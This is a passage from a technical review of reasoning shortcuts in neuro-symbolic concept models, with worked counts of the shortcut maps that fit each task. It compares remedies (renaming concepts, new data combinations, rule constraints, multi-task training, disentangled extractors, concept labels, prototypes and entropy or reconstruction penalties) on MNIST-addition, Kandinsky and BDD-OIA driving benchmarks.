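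Galván-López and colleagues use the gap between concept and label scores as their main sign of shortcuts, but this gap also depends on how many concepts a label requires. In another of their experiments, the model classifies 4 × 4 Sudoku boards of handwritten digits as valid or invalid. Soft-PNet classified 98.6% of the digits correctly but only 89.8% of the boards. To accept a valid board, it has to classify all 16 digits correctly, and the chance of that is about 0.986¹⁶, or 80%. If half of the boards are valid and it rejects nearly all the invalid ones, it will classify about 90% of the boards correctly, which matches the observed result. The gap therefore comes from small errors adding up, and comparing gaps between tasks would be misleading.

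### Matching concepts after training

A model sometimes gets a low concept score only because it gives the concepts the wrong names. Sudoku's rules don't depend on which digit is which, so a model could tell the four digits apart perfectly, misname them, and still judge every board correctly. If it assigned the names at random, it would name one in four digits correctly on average, the same as a model that guesses. In the Sudoku experiment, soft grounding read 31.8% of the digits correctly, so wrong names and guessing could each be part of the explanation. Wrong names can't be the whole explanation, because soft grounding judged only 75.8% of the boards correctly.

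Some researchers therefore match the learned concepts to the true ones after training. They take a small annotated sample, build the confusion matrix, and look for the one-to-one renaming of the model's outputs that agrees best with the annotations. With ten digits there are about 3.6 million renamings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

Renaming can work well even when raw digit accuracy is 0%, as it is for the classifier that reads every MNIST-EvenOdd digit off by 5. This classifier swaps digits in pairs, for example reading every 4 as 9 and every 9 as 4. Renaming its ten outputs raises its digit accuracy to 100% and also corrects the mixed sums.

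Renaming can't fix the classifier that misreads only the even digits. It outputs 9 for both 4 and 9, so any name for that output is wrong for one of them, and the classifier's accuracy stays at 50% even under the best renaming. The driving extractor that reads pedestrians as red lights has the same problem, because no new name for its red-light output can separate the two hazards. Of the 35 shortcuts on MNIST-EvenOdd, 34 merge at least two digits, and only the one that shifts all ten digits by 5 just renames them.

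Marconato and colleagues state more generally that matching works only if the extractor has learned the true concepts up to a reordering of its outputs and a reversible renaming of each concept's values. They consider this unlikely to happen by chance. The extractor must avoid merges to meet this condition, but avoiding them isn't enough. Of the 26 shortcuts for the stop rule, five merge nothing, but only one of these just swaps the two names. Another predicts "both" for a lone red light and "red light" when both hazards are present. Its pedestrian output depends on both true concepts, so renaming single outputs can't correct it. A lookup table for whole combinations could, but for the 21 yes-or-no concepts of BDD-OIA it would need over two million entries.

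If a model learns its own rules, as a concept bottleneck model does, a builder who reorders the concepts also has to reorder the final layer's weights to match. Otherwise the layer would apply the weight for red lights to pedestrians. In a neuro-symbolic predictor with fixed rules, the builder reorders the extractor's outputs before passing them to the rules.

Matching can also hide a shortcut from readers of a paper. The driving extractor with swapped names has a perfect concept score after matching, but if someone deploys it without the renaming, its explanations are wrong and the ambulance does not stop for lone pedestrians. An evaluation should therefore report the concept score both before and after matching, and measure the score after matching on annotated images that were not used to choose the new names.

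## Changing the rules, the data or the architecture

Renaming concepts after training can repair only shortcuts that keep distinct concepts separate. To remove the others, a builder has to act before training, by adding combinations to the data, adding constraints to the rules, training on several tasks at once, or limiting what the network can look at when it predicts a concept. Each of these changes can reduce the number of maps that fit the training labels, so the builder can work out much of the benefit by counting those maps before making the change.

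### Adding combinations to the data

If a training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a shared digit classifier can fit it with 60 different assignments of values to digits. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8. To fit 5 + 5 = 10, the classifier must read 5 as 5, and to fit 4 + 5 = 9 it must then read 4 as 4. Six assignments remain, one for each way of splitting 5 between the digits 3 and 2. To fit 5 + 3 = 8, the classifier must also read 3 as 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 then requires it to read 2 as 2, which leaves only the intended assignment.

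A misreading goes undetected in a sum only if an equal and opposite misreading cancels it. If the classifier reads 4 one too high, it has to read 5 one too low. A digit added to itself is so informative because both errors are the same, as in 5 + 5, and can't cancel. Adding 5 + 3 without 5 + 5 would also have left six assignments. The sum 5 + 3 links the four digits in a chain, but errors that alternate in sign along the chain still cancel. For example, reading 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 gets all three sums right.

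More images of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 would help the classifier recognise sloppy handwriting but would not rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut that gives the right answer for one image of a sum gives it for every image of that sum.

A builder can use the same arithmetic to choose which new combination to collect. MNIST-EvenOdd has 35 shortcuts because no training sum pairs an even digit with an odd one. Adding 0 + 1 = 1 to the training set would remove all of them. In every shortcut that fits the existing sums, the classifier reads 0 and 1 either correctly or too high, so errors in this sum can't cancel. Adding 4 + 9 = 13 instead would leave five shortcuts, because the classifier can read 4 too high and 9 too low by the same amount. Of the 25 possible mixed sums, 12 would remove every shortcut and 13 would leave at least five.

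All this depends on the classifier processing each digit separately. A network that processes a pair as a whole can treat the 5 in 5 + 5 differently from the 5 in 4 + 5. It still has ten ways to get 9 and six ways to get 5, and the new sums add nine ways to get 10 and nine ways to get 8, so 10 × 6 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 maps fit the four pairs. Wider coverage prevents surprises on pairs such a network would otherwise never have seen, but it doesn't correct the concepts on any pair.

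Examples of new combinations need only ordinary labels, so adding them takes little effort when they are easy to find. This is harder for street scenes, because nobody can safely stage the rare combinations. Even data covering every combination would leave some shortcuts under the plain stop rule.

### Adding constraints to the rules

An extra rule can separate two concepts that the existing rules treat alike, without any new labels. For the driving task, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the constraint that red and green lights exclude each other. Suppose an extractor mistakes pedestrians for red lights but recognises green lights correctly. When a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, the extractor predicts both a red and a green light, which the new rule forbids. If training penalises forbidden combinations, it will now discourage this mistake.

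The constraint has an effect only if the training data include cases that test it. If no training image shows a pedestrian together with a green light, the forbidden combination never occurs and the shortcut remains.

Training must also push the extractor to report green lights. The plain stop rule doesn't do this, so the extractor can output "no green light" for every image without breaking the constraint. The stricter driving rule also requires a green light before the car may go, which prevents this on open roads. But a network that processes the whole image can still suppress its green output whenever it detects a pedestrian, and report only a red light.

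Red and green never occur together, so only six of the eight combinations of the three concepts can occur, and five of them mean "stop". Without the constraint, an unrestricted extractor can map each of these five to any of seven "stop" combinations, which gives $7^5 = 16{,}807$ fitting maps. The constraint forbids two of the seven, which still leaves $5^5 = 3{,}125$ maps. The constraint rules out much more if the green output can depend only on green lights. Images labelled "go" then force that output to detect green lights, so the extractor can fit the "stop" label on an image of a pedestrian at a green light only by reporting both the green light and the pedestrian.

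A new constraint also has to be true of the images. At some junctions, an image can show a red light for the turning lane beside a green light for the lane ahead. If the concepts record only which lights are visible, the exclusion rule forbids the correct reading of that image, and training will push the extractor towards a wrong one. Whoever writes a constraint must know the domain well enough to spot such cases.

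The builder can't edit the addition rule in this way. The rule already fully defines the relation between the digits and their sum, and any further restriction on the digits would be false for some pair. The ambiguity in the two-sum example comes from the missing pairs, so the builder has to supply more pairs or another kind of label.

There is little experimental evidence for editing rules. The overview's table of remedies lists rule editing as untested on all four benchmark families it covers. Takemura and colleagues' repair procedure also adds constraints, but each one only fixes a single reading, as a concept label would. On CLE4EVR, their standard way of choosing these constraints failed. Choosing at random worked in 80% of runs but needed 7.1 constraints on average, for a task with only eight unknowns. These results provide little evidence about whether one well-chosen general rule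 would help.

### Training on several tasks at once

A builder who can't change a rule may be able to add a second one with its own labels. The network then predicts the concepts once, and each task derives its label from them. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that training on the average loss of several tasks has the same deterministic optima as training on one task whose rules combine them all. If $\beta_t$ is the function that gives the label for task $t$, the number of fitting maps is

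$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\{\beta_t(\alpha(g)) = \beta_t(g)\ \text{for all tasks}\ t\ \text{and all}\ g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)\}$$

A map now has to get every label of every task right, so an extra task can lower the count but never raise it.

How far the number of shortcuts falls depends on the task. If the earlier pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2) each have a second label for whether the first digit is greater than the second, that label is "no" for (4, 5) and "yes" for (3, 2). Of the ten ways to make 9, five have a first digit that is not greater. Of the six ways to make 5, three have a first digit that is greater. That leaves 5 × 3 = 15 assignments, of which one is correct and 14 are shortcuts. One shortcut maps 4 to 3, 5 to 6, 3 to 4 and 2 to 1.

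Marconato and colleagues recommend pairing the sum with the product instead, and mistakenly state that only the intended assignment then fits. Two digits with sum 9 and product 20 must be 4 and 5, the solutions of $t^2 - 9t + 20 = 0$, but the sum and product don't determine which is which. A classifier that reads every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 still gets 5 + 4 = 9 and 5 × 4 = 20. It can swap 2 and 3 in the same way, since 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 × 3 = 6. Each pair can be read in two ways, so four assignments fit.

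| Labels for each pair | Readings of (4, 5) | Readings of (3, 2) | Fitting assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| sum, and whether the first digit is greater | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| sum and product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product is still the better task to pair with the sum, because together they determine which two digits are present. But both operations ignore order, and adding another task that ignores order would not help. The comparison removes the remaining shortcuts because it treats the two positions differently. A builder choosing a second task should therefore look at which shortcuts survive the first and pick a task on which they predict the wrong labels.

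Together, the three labels determine both digits of any pair, in the right order, so they would remove every shortcut, even for a network that reads pairs as a whole. Addition data alone cannot do this, however much there is. But supplying all three labels gives the same information as labeling the digits themselves, so using several tasks saves annotation work mainly when the extra labels already exist for some other reason.

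The ambulance example has the same problem. Suppose each street image also has a label for what an ambulance should do in an emergency, which is to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian. "Neither" and "red light" now each have their own pair of labels, and only "pedestrian" and "both" still share one. The count for an unrestricted extractor drops from 27 to $1 \times 1 \times 2^2 = 4$. The three remaining shortcuts never miss a pedestrian and are wrong only about whether there is also a red light. This is much safer, but the emergency label is equivalent to a label for the pedestrian concept.

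### How well several tasks work in practice

Marconato and colleagues tested sums and products together on MNIST-AddMul, which has 1,680 training examples and contains only the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). One network read each digit separately. The table gives F1 scores for the labels and then for the digits, averaged over ten runs.

| Training labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
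|---|---|---|---|
| sum only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| product only | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| sum and product | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

The sums allow exactly one shortcut, in which the model reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. With this shortcut the model misreads every digit, which fits the digit scores of 0.0. But only the semantic loss got nearly all the sums right. The other two methods scored about 68, roughly the score expected from getting two of the three sums right, so their errors are partly failures of training.

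The products don't constrain how the classifier reads a 2, because 2 occurs only in 0 × 2 = 0. They also allow the classifier to swap 1 and 3. With ten possible readings for 2, there are 2 × 10 = 20 assignments that fit the products. (The paper gives 2 × 4, as if the network could choose only among four digits, but the paper's shortcut for addition reads a 3 as a 4.) The semantic loss and the logic tensor network never recognised a 2, which explains why their digit scores were near three quarters.

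With both labels, only the intended assignment fits. The swap that still fits the labels in the two-sum example fails here because the pairs share digits. For example, a classifier that swapped 0 and 1 would get the first sum and product right, but it would read the 1 in (1, 3) as 0, so the product would be 0 instead of 3. The experiment therefore confirms the counting argument in a case where only one assignment fits. It doesn't show that sums and products are enough in general, and three pairs of digits are much simpler than a street scene. The overview lists no test of multi-task training outside the family of digit-addition tasks.

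### Reading each object separately

The remaining remedy is to restrict the network's architecture. A disentangled extractor processes each object separately, so it can't swap the two digits of a sum or classify one digit differently depending on the other. Using the same classifier for every object also reduces the number of examples the network needs.

Marconato and colleagues named disentanglement as a promising direction in a short 2023 paper and tested it in a longer paper later that year. They used three-bit XOR and MNIST addition, with every combination in the training data. For each method, they trained models from new random starts until 30 had reached a likelihood of at least 0.95, so that poor training could not explain any wrong concepts. The table shows how many of each method's 30 models had learned a shortcut.

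| Task and extractor | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| three-bit XOR, read together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| three-bit XOR, read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST addition, read together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| MNIST addition, read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is the clearest result for any remedy in this section, and it needed no extra labels. The zeros are expected from the counts, because separate reading leaves only one fitting map in each task, down from $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ for three-bit XOR.

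But both tasks suit the remedy unusually well. The XOR networks received the bits themselves instead of images, and the version that read each bit separately used the same map for all three. With two bits, this design would still have allowed the shortcut of inverting both, because reading objects separately can't prevent a classifier from making the same mistake on every object.

Reading the digits separately also fails when the training data lacks some digit combinations. On MNIST-EvenOdd, where every model read the digits separately, the semantic loss scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits, and DeepProbLog scored 85.1 and 0.1. In the runs that Marconato and colleagues show for DeepProbLog and the logic tensor network, the classifier used only three of its ten outputs. The eight training sums allow just two shortcuts that use three outputs. One gets all eight sums right and all ten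 digits wrong: it reads 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3, reads 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5, and reads 4 and 9 as 7.

According to the overview's table of remedies, disentanglement did not prevent all shortcuts on Kandinsky, the task with patterns of coloured shapes. The table also lists disentanglement as untested on the addition family, but this leaves out the 2023 results.

### Why street scenes are harder to separate

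Digit images come already separated, but the objects in a dashcam image have to be located first. Marconato and colleagues suggest using hand-drawn boxes, which few datasets have, or an object detector, which adds its own errors.

Even a perfect detector would not remove the driving shortcut. Suppose it cuts out every object, and one classifier labels each cutout as a red light, a pedestrian or something else. To fit the images labelled "go", the classifier must call harmless objects "something else". It must treat a lone red light and a lone pedestrian as hazards, but it can give either hazard name to each. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 ways to name them that fit the labels. One is correct, and the other three are shortcuts that call both objects red lights, call both pedestrians, or swap the two names.

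The earlier count of zero shortcuts for the stop rule applies only if only red lights can influence the red-light output. To build such a network, someone must first tell lights and people apart, for instance with a detector trained on labelled pedestrians, which already relies on concept labels.

The BDD-OIA experiments did not test separation. The main text of the 2023 paper describes all models after the first experiment as disentangled, but according to the appendix, an object detector processed the frames and a single network then predicted all 21 concepts together from one list of image features. For that design, the paper's formula gives about $10^{903}$ fitting maps.

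Detection errors can also damage concepts that would otherwise have been correct. If the detector misses a pedestrian in an image labelled "stop", the classifier may receive only a cutout of a parked car. It can then fit the label only by classifying the car as a hazard.

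## Supplying concept labels or examples

An annotator can tell a network which object in an image is a pedestrian, which the network can't learn just from having the image split into objects. Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy for shortcuts because it corrects the concepts themselves. But training on decisions was meant to avoid this labelling, and in their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues describe finding an effective remedy that doesn't require much annotation as an open problem. The practical question is how few concept labels are enough.

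### Concept labels as a second loss

Suppose annotators have marked the concepts in a set $I$ on some of the training images. For those images, training adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x; K) \;-\; \eta \sum_{i \in I} \log p(C_i = g_i \mid x)$$

Here $g_i$ is the value the annotator gave to concept $i$, and the weight $\eta$ sets how much the concept labels contribute to the loss. In the first driving example, the extractor gave a pedestrian a probability of 0.2, and the label loss for "stop" was only 0.08. If an annotator has marked a pedestrian in that image, the second sum adds −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, so raising that probability would now reduce the loss substantially.

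If annotators mark every concept in every image and all combinations occur, only the intended map fits. With fewer labels, some shortcuts remain. For an extractor that processes the whole image, Marconato and colleagues count $\prod_y M_y^{M_y - \nu_y}$ fitting maps, where $M_y$ is the number of combinations with label $y$ and $\nu_y$ is how many of them have concept labels. Under the stop rule, labelling images of lone pedestrians reduces the count from $3^3 = 27$ to $3^2 = 9$. The maps can be counted in the same way when annotators mark only one concept.

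| What annotators mark | Fitting maps | Can the ambulance miss a pedestrian? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 27 | yes |
| both concepts, in images of lone pedestrians | 9 | yes, at a red light |
| red lights, in every image | 4 | yes, at a red light |
| pedestrians, in every image | 4 | no |
| both concepts, in every image | 1 | no |

In the second row, an extractor can predict "pedestrian" for a lone pedestrian and "red light" when both hazards are present. It fits every concept label and every driving label, because a flexible network can treat a pedestrian beside a red light as a separate case. The third and fourth rows cost the same, but only the fourth makes the ambulance safe. A builder with a small budget should therefore label the concept that later rules will depend on. (Another way to choose is to label the concepts about which a shortcut-aware model is uncertain.)

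### Why labelling two digits failed

MNIST-EvenOdd should be an easy case for partial labels. A shared digit classifier can map the digits in 36 ways that fit the dataset's eight sums, but once it reads 4 and 9 correctly, the sums determine the other eight digits. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues labelled these two digits and trained three kinds of predictor. The table gives F1 scores for the sums and then for the digits, averaged over ten runs. The last row adds an entropy term, which rewards the model for using all ten digits equally often.

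| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| sums, with 4s and 9s labelled | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| the same, plus the entropy term | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |

The labels alone barely helped two of the three predictors. The counting argument applies to models that fit both the sums and the concept labels, and these models didn't. In the DeepProbLog run that the paper shows, the classifier misread even the 4s and 9s. The semantic-loss model read those two digits correctly but misread others. It can do this because a separate layer predicts the sum, so the digits don't have to add up to it.

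For the logic tensor network, the weight on the concept labels was part of the problem. Marconato and colleagues found that the labels interfered with the main objective and chose a weight of 0.01. They selected settings first by the score on the sums. Because a shortcut already gets the sums right, they had little reason to prefer a weight large enough to change the concepts. Choosing the weight by the concept score on a few annotated validation images would be safer.

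Adding data without concept labels can make the problem worse. *Right for the Right Reasons* reports that an ordinary DeepProbLog model with a fixed set of concept labels on BDD-OIA gets a lower concept score as more frames with only action labels are added.

### Full concept labels on dashcam images

BDD-OIA has annotations for all 21 concepts, so Marconato and colleagues could also test the effect of plentiful concept labels. The table gives F1 scores for DeepProbLog.

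| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| concept labels only, rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and reduced its standard deviation across runs from 6.2 to 0.1. They also lowered the action score by about 3 points.

The extractor in the last row was trained on concept labels alone, with no driving decisions that a shortcut could get right, yet it reached only 60.3. Another group's model, which uses concept labels but no driving rules, reached 62.1. Shortcuts therefore can't explain why all of these models stop at about 60. The remaining errors more likely come from image features that lack the necessary detail and from faulty annotations.

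### Learning from one example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method in *Right for the Right Reasons* uses a handful of labelled examples differently. Instead of adding them to a large loss where they may have little influence, it defines each concept by its examples. For digits, it works as follows:

1. A network turns each digit image into a list of 64 numbers, called its embedding.
2. The embeddings of the labelled 4s are averaged to give the prototype for 4, and likewise for the other digits. With one labelled 4, the prototype is just that image's embedding.
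3. The model classifies a new image by its distance to each prototype, so that closer prototypes get a higher probability.
4. Training adjusts the network to satisfy the rules on the unlabelled pairs. If a digit has spare labelled examples, training also adjusts the network to classify those correctly. The prototypes are recomputed as the network changes.

If $z$ is the embedding of an image and $\mu_c$ the prototype of concept value $c$, the probability is

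$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - \mu_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert z - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2)}$$

Suppose an image has a squared distance of 1 to the prototype for 4 and 2 to the prototype for 9, and is far from all other prototypes. Its probability of being a 4 is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-2}) \approx 0.73$. To learn the shortcut that reads 4 as 9, the network would have to embed most 4s closer to the labelled 9 than to the labelled 4. This is possible, but hard for a network that gives similar images similar embeddings.

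Andolfi and Giunchiglia explain the method's success with a theorem that each prototype's pull on an embedding, through the gradient, depends on both the rule violation and the probability the model already gives the prototype's concept. But an ordinary softmax classifier has a gradient of the same form, with freely learned weights in place of the prototypes. The more important difference is probably that the labelled examples fix the prototypes' positions.

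### What the shortcut theorem assumes

A second theorem counts the shortcuts that remain. A fitting map must get every training label right and must also leave unchanged every concept value that has at least one labelled example. If every value has an example, only the intended map remains. One example per value thus achieves the same count as labelling every occurrence of every concept. (The printed formula joins two conditions with "and" where it needs "if", and read literally it would usually count no maps at all.)

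The theorem assumes that the embeddings form clean clusters. All images of one digit must be closest to the same prototype, and different digits must be closest to different prototypes, although a prototype may have the wrong name. This is a strong assumption because it excludes every shortcut that merges digits. On MNIST-EvenOdd, it removes 34 of the 35 shortcuts without any labels. The remaining shortcut shifts every digit by 5, so a single labelled image of any digit would remove it.

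In practice, one label isn't enough. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested the effect of having no example for some concept values, placing the missing prototypes near the average of the known ones. On Kand-Logic, the Kandinsky task with three shapes and three colours, leaving out one value reduced DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 94 to 65, and leaving out two reduced it to 42. Under the clustering assumption, leaving out one value should not have lowered the score, since the two known shapes or colours determine the third by elimination. The model therefore seems to need the examples to form the clusters as well as to name them.

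### How well prototypes work

Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled ten images for MNIST-EvenOdd, one per digit, and nine objects for Kand-Logic, one for each pairing of shape and colour. They compared prototypes with ordinary extractors pretrained on the same examples plus more than 150 altered copies, such as rotated or shifted digits. On MNIST-EvenOdd, they also tried repeating the pretraining before every round of training on the sums. The table shows the percentage of concepts identified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

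| Task | Method | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | no concept labels | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | pretraining | 64 | 52 | 51 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | repeated pretraining | 84 | 95 | 27 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | prototypes | 97 | 98 | 95 |
| Kand-Logic | no concept labels | 39 | 35 | 36 |
| Kand-Logic | pretraining | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Kand-Logic | prototypes | 94 | 92 | 91 |

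On MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes were the only method that worked with all three predictors. Pretraining results had standard deviations of 22 to 25 points, compared with 1 to 3 for prototypes. On Kand-Logic, pretraining identified the concepts almost as well as prototypes did, but label accuracy differed more. DeepProbLog predicted 99% of labels correctly with prototypes and 81% with pretraining.

With prototypes, the semantic loss reached 97% accuracy on the sums in the digit task but an F1 of only 74. The low F1 is probably an artefact of averaging over the different sums. The training data contain only three. If the test data also contain only three, a single prediction of a fourth sum would add a score of 0 to the average and reduce an F1 of 98 to about 74.

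When Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 frames of BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 8 to 16 and its collapse score fell from 0.82 to 0.35. The paper's concept frequencies cast doubt on their claim that this is a clear improvement. If the test frames have similar frequencies and the score averages the F1 of the 21 concepts, a model that always answered "yes" would score about 20. One that always answered "no" would get about 88% of the concept values right, whereas the prototype model got 60%. The lower collapse score is also weak evidence of improvement, because scattered errors can increase the number of concept combinations a model predicts. The share of actions predicted correctly fell from 77% to 63%.

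### What the labels cost

The next table lists the number of concept labels and the change in DeepProbLog's concept F1. The figure for 4s and 9s assumes that all training pairs are equally common, so that half of the 6,720 pairs contain one of these digits.

| Task and method | Concept labels | F1 without them | F1 with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, every 4 and 9 | about 3,360 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
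| MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes | 10 | 4 | 96 |
| Kand-Logic, prototypes | 18 | 25 | 94 |
| BDD-OIA, prototypes | 2,646 | 8 | 16 |
| BDD-OIA, every concept in every frame | about 336,000 | 39.4 | 60.5 |

The two BDD-OIA rows come from different papers and start from very different scores, so only the change within each row is informative. On the digit task, how the method used the labels mattered far more than their number. Labels that covered every concept value also helped. So did concept rehearsal in the continual-learning experiments, where only 1% of the examples needed labels.

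At three seconds per answer, annotating 126 frames takes a little over two hours, and annotating the whole training set takes 280 hours. Finding suitable frames takes more time, since annotators marked a person in only 116 of the 16,080 training frames, about one in 140.

### Labels from foundation models

A foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, could supply the labels instead. A builder would show it each frame and ask whether there is a pedestrian, a red light and so on. Computing time would replace most of the 280 hours, and people would check a sample of the answers.

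The damage from wrong answers depends on whether they follow a pattern. If the foundation model misses 10% of pedestrians at random, an extractor that fits these labels as well as possible gives each pedestrian a probability of 0.9, so its most probable prediction is still correct. If the model instead misses every pedestrian at night, the concept labels push the pedestrian output towards zero in those images, but the label "stop" still requires a hazard. If the red-light output has no labels of its own, the extractor can satisfy both losses by reporting a red light, so the wrong labels would produce the familiar shortcut in night images only.

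Checking the foundation model's answers against the rules can catch some of these mistakes without human review. If the model finds neither a pedestrian nor a red light in an image labelled "stop", at least one of its answers must be wrong. But if it mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, its answers still entail "stop" and pass the check. The mistakes that remain undetected are those that match a shortcut, so people have to look for them.

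Because pedestrians are rare, an overall error rate won't reveal such mistakes. A foundation model that never reported a person would still agree with the BDD-OIA annotations for that concept in 99.3% of the training frames. The builder needs to know how many pedestrians the model misses, separately for conditions such as night and rain.

### What remains unsolved on real roads

Human annotations can also contain systematic errors. On BDD-OIA, concept labels did not prevent collapse for left turns. Marconato and colleagues explain that in many frames where turning left is possible, annotators had marked the necessary concepts as absent, so the models learned to predict them as absent.

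Errors in the concept names may be part of the problem. Marconato and colleagues list 154 frames with a lane for turning left and 6,081 with one for turning right. Andolfi and Giunchiglia, who count only the training frames, list 4,303 for left and 115 for right. One of the tables must have left and right swapped, and if the code has the same error, it could explain the missing left-turn concepts. Both papers also list a rider as an obstacle in about 23% of frames and a car in only about 1%, which is hard to believe for city traffic.

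Other problems come from labelling single frames of a video. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show a frame with the label "rider" in which the rider is already far away, so only the earlier frames explain the label. Some frames have both "move forward" and "stop" labelled as correct actions, a combination the rules forbid.

The most serious problem is that the pedestrian label records why the car stopped, whereas the rules depend on who is on the road. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames with people crossing the street. In one, the people are the only reason to stop, and the annotation includes a pedestrian. In the other, the light is also red, and the annotation leaves the pedestrians out because the car stopped for the light. An extractor that perfectly reproduced these annotations would report only a red light in the second frame, and the ambulance would drive on while people were crossing.

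## Adding training objectives that need no concept labels

Concept labels take time to collect and can be wrong, so researchers have also looked for ways to improve concepts without them. Most of these methods add a term to the training loss that penalises some kinds of shortcut, such as reading two different digits as the same one. A network can learn from unlabelled images that a 4 looks different from a 9, but not which number either shape represents. Most of these terms can therefore help it separate concepts but not assign them the right meanings.

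### Reconstruction

A reconstruction penalty requires a second network, the decoder, which tries to redraw the input from the extractor's output. Concepts say nothing about handwriting, so the extractor also outputs some style variables $z$. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues add the penalty

$$\mathcal{R}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,z)\sim p(c,z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\psi(x \mid c, z)\big]$$

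where $p_\psi(x \mid c,z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the original image. If the extractor reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the decoder receives a 4 in both cases and can't tell which digit to draw, so the penalty stays high.

They prove that a deterministic map minimises this penalty exactly when it sends different concept combinations in the training data to different concept predictions. Under the stop rule, the penalty leaves 6 of the 27 fitting maps. It excludes the extractor that reads pedestrians as red lights, but not the one that swaps the two. For the two sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it leaves 36 of the 60 fitting assignments, provided the decoder redraws each digit from that digit's concept alone. A decoder that receives both concepts can distinguish the two pairs by their sums, and the penalty then excludes nothing. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues gives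 one of the 36 remaining assignments, which reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 2 as 4 and 3 as 1.

The proof assumes that the concepts and the style variables contain no information about each other, but the penalty doesn't enforce this. If $z$ encodes whether the digit was a 2 or a 5, the decoder can redraw both correctly even when the model has merged them into one concept. Street scenes are harder still, because the decoder would have to redraw a pedestrian separately from the background, and the overview concludes that this requires bounding boxes or segmentation masks.

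### Entropy over a batch

Entropy maximisation rewards the extractor for using all its concept values about equally often. It averages the predictions over a batch of images and adds the penalty

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H\big[p(c_i)\big]$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts, $p(c_i)$ is the average prediction for concept $i$, and $H$ is its entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A digit classifier that uses only three of its ten outputs gets a high penalty.

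But the penalty also assumes that the concept values are about equally common, and most street images show no pedestrian. Suppose again that of 100 street images, 40 show only a red light, 4 only a pedestrian, 1 both and 55 neither. All four extractors in the table get every label right.

| Extractor | Predicts a red light | Predicts a pedestrian | Entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| intended | 41% | 5% | 0.37 |
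| pedestrians read as red lights | 45% | 0% | 0.50 |
| names swapped | 5% | 41% | 0.37 |
| both hazards predicted at every stop | 45% | 45% | 0.01 |

The penalty discourages the extractor that never predicts a pedestrian, but it strongly favours the one that predicts both hazards at every stop, which is also a shortcut. A version of the penalty that spreads predictions over whole combinations would penalise the second extractor, but it would still give a lower penalty to one that divides the "stop" images evenly among the three hazard combinations than to the correct extractor.

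Marconato and colleagues tested both objectives on MNIST-EvenOdd. The table gives F1 scores for the sums and then for the digits, averaged over ten runs.

| Added objective | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
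| both | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |

Only the logic tensor network learned any digits, and with the entropy term alone it lost 16 points on the sums. The other two models' failures are consistent with the theory, because one of the 35 shortcuts on this task misreads every digit by 5. This shortcut merges no digits and uses all ten outputs, so neither objective penalises it more than the correct reading. A model that learned it would get all the sums right and all the digits wrong, as DeepProbLog nearly did with the entropy term. The digit scores alone can't confirm that a model learned this shortcut, because shortcuts that merge digits can also score zero.

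On the BDD-OIA driving task, the entropy term raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 39.4 to 48.1 and its action F1 from 71.4 to 72.1. It also reduced the standard deviation of concept F1 from 6.2 to 0.3, and it takes almost no computation. But for some actions, the models still mapped every true combination of concepts to the same predicted combination, and full concept labels brought concept F1 to 60.5.

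### Contrastive learning

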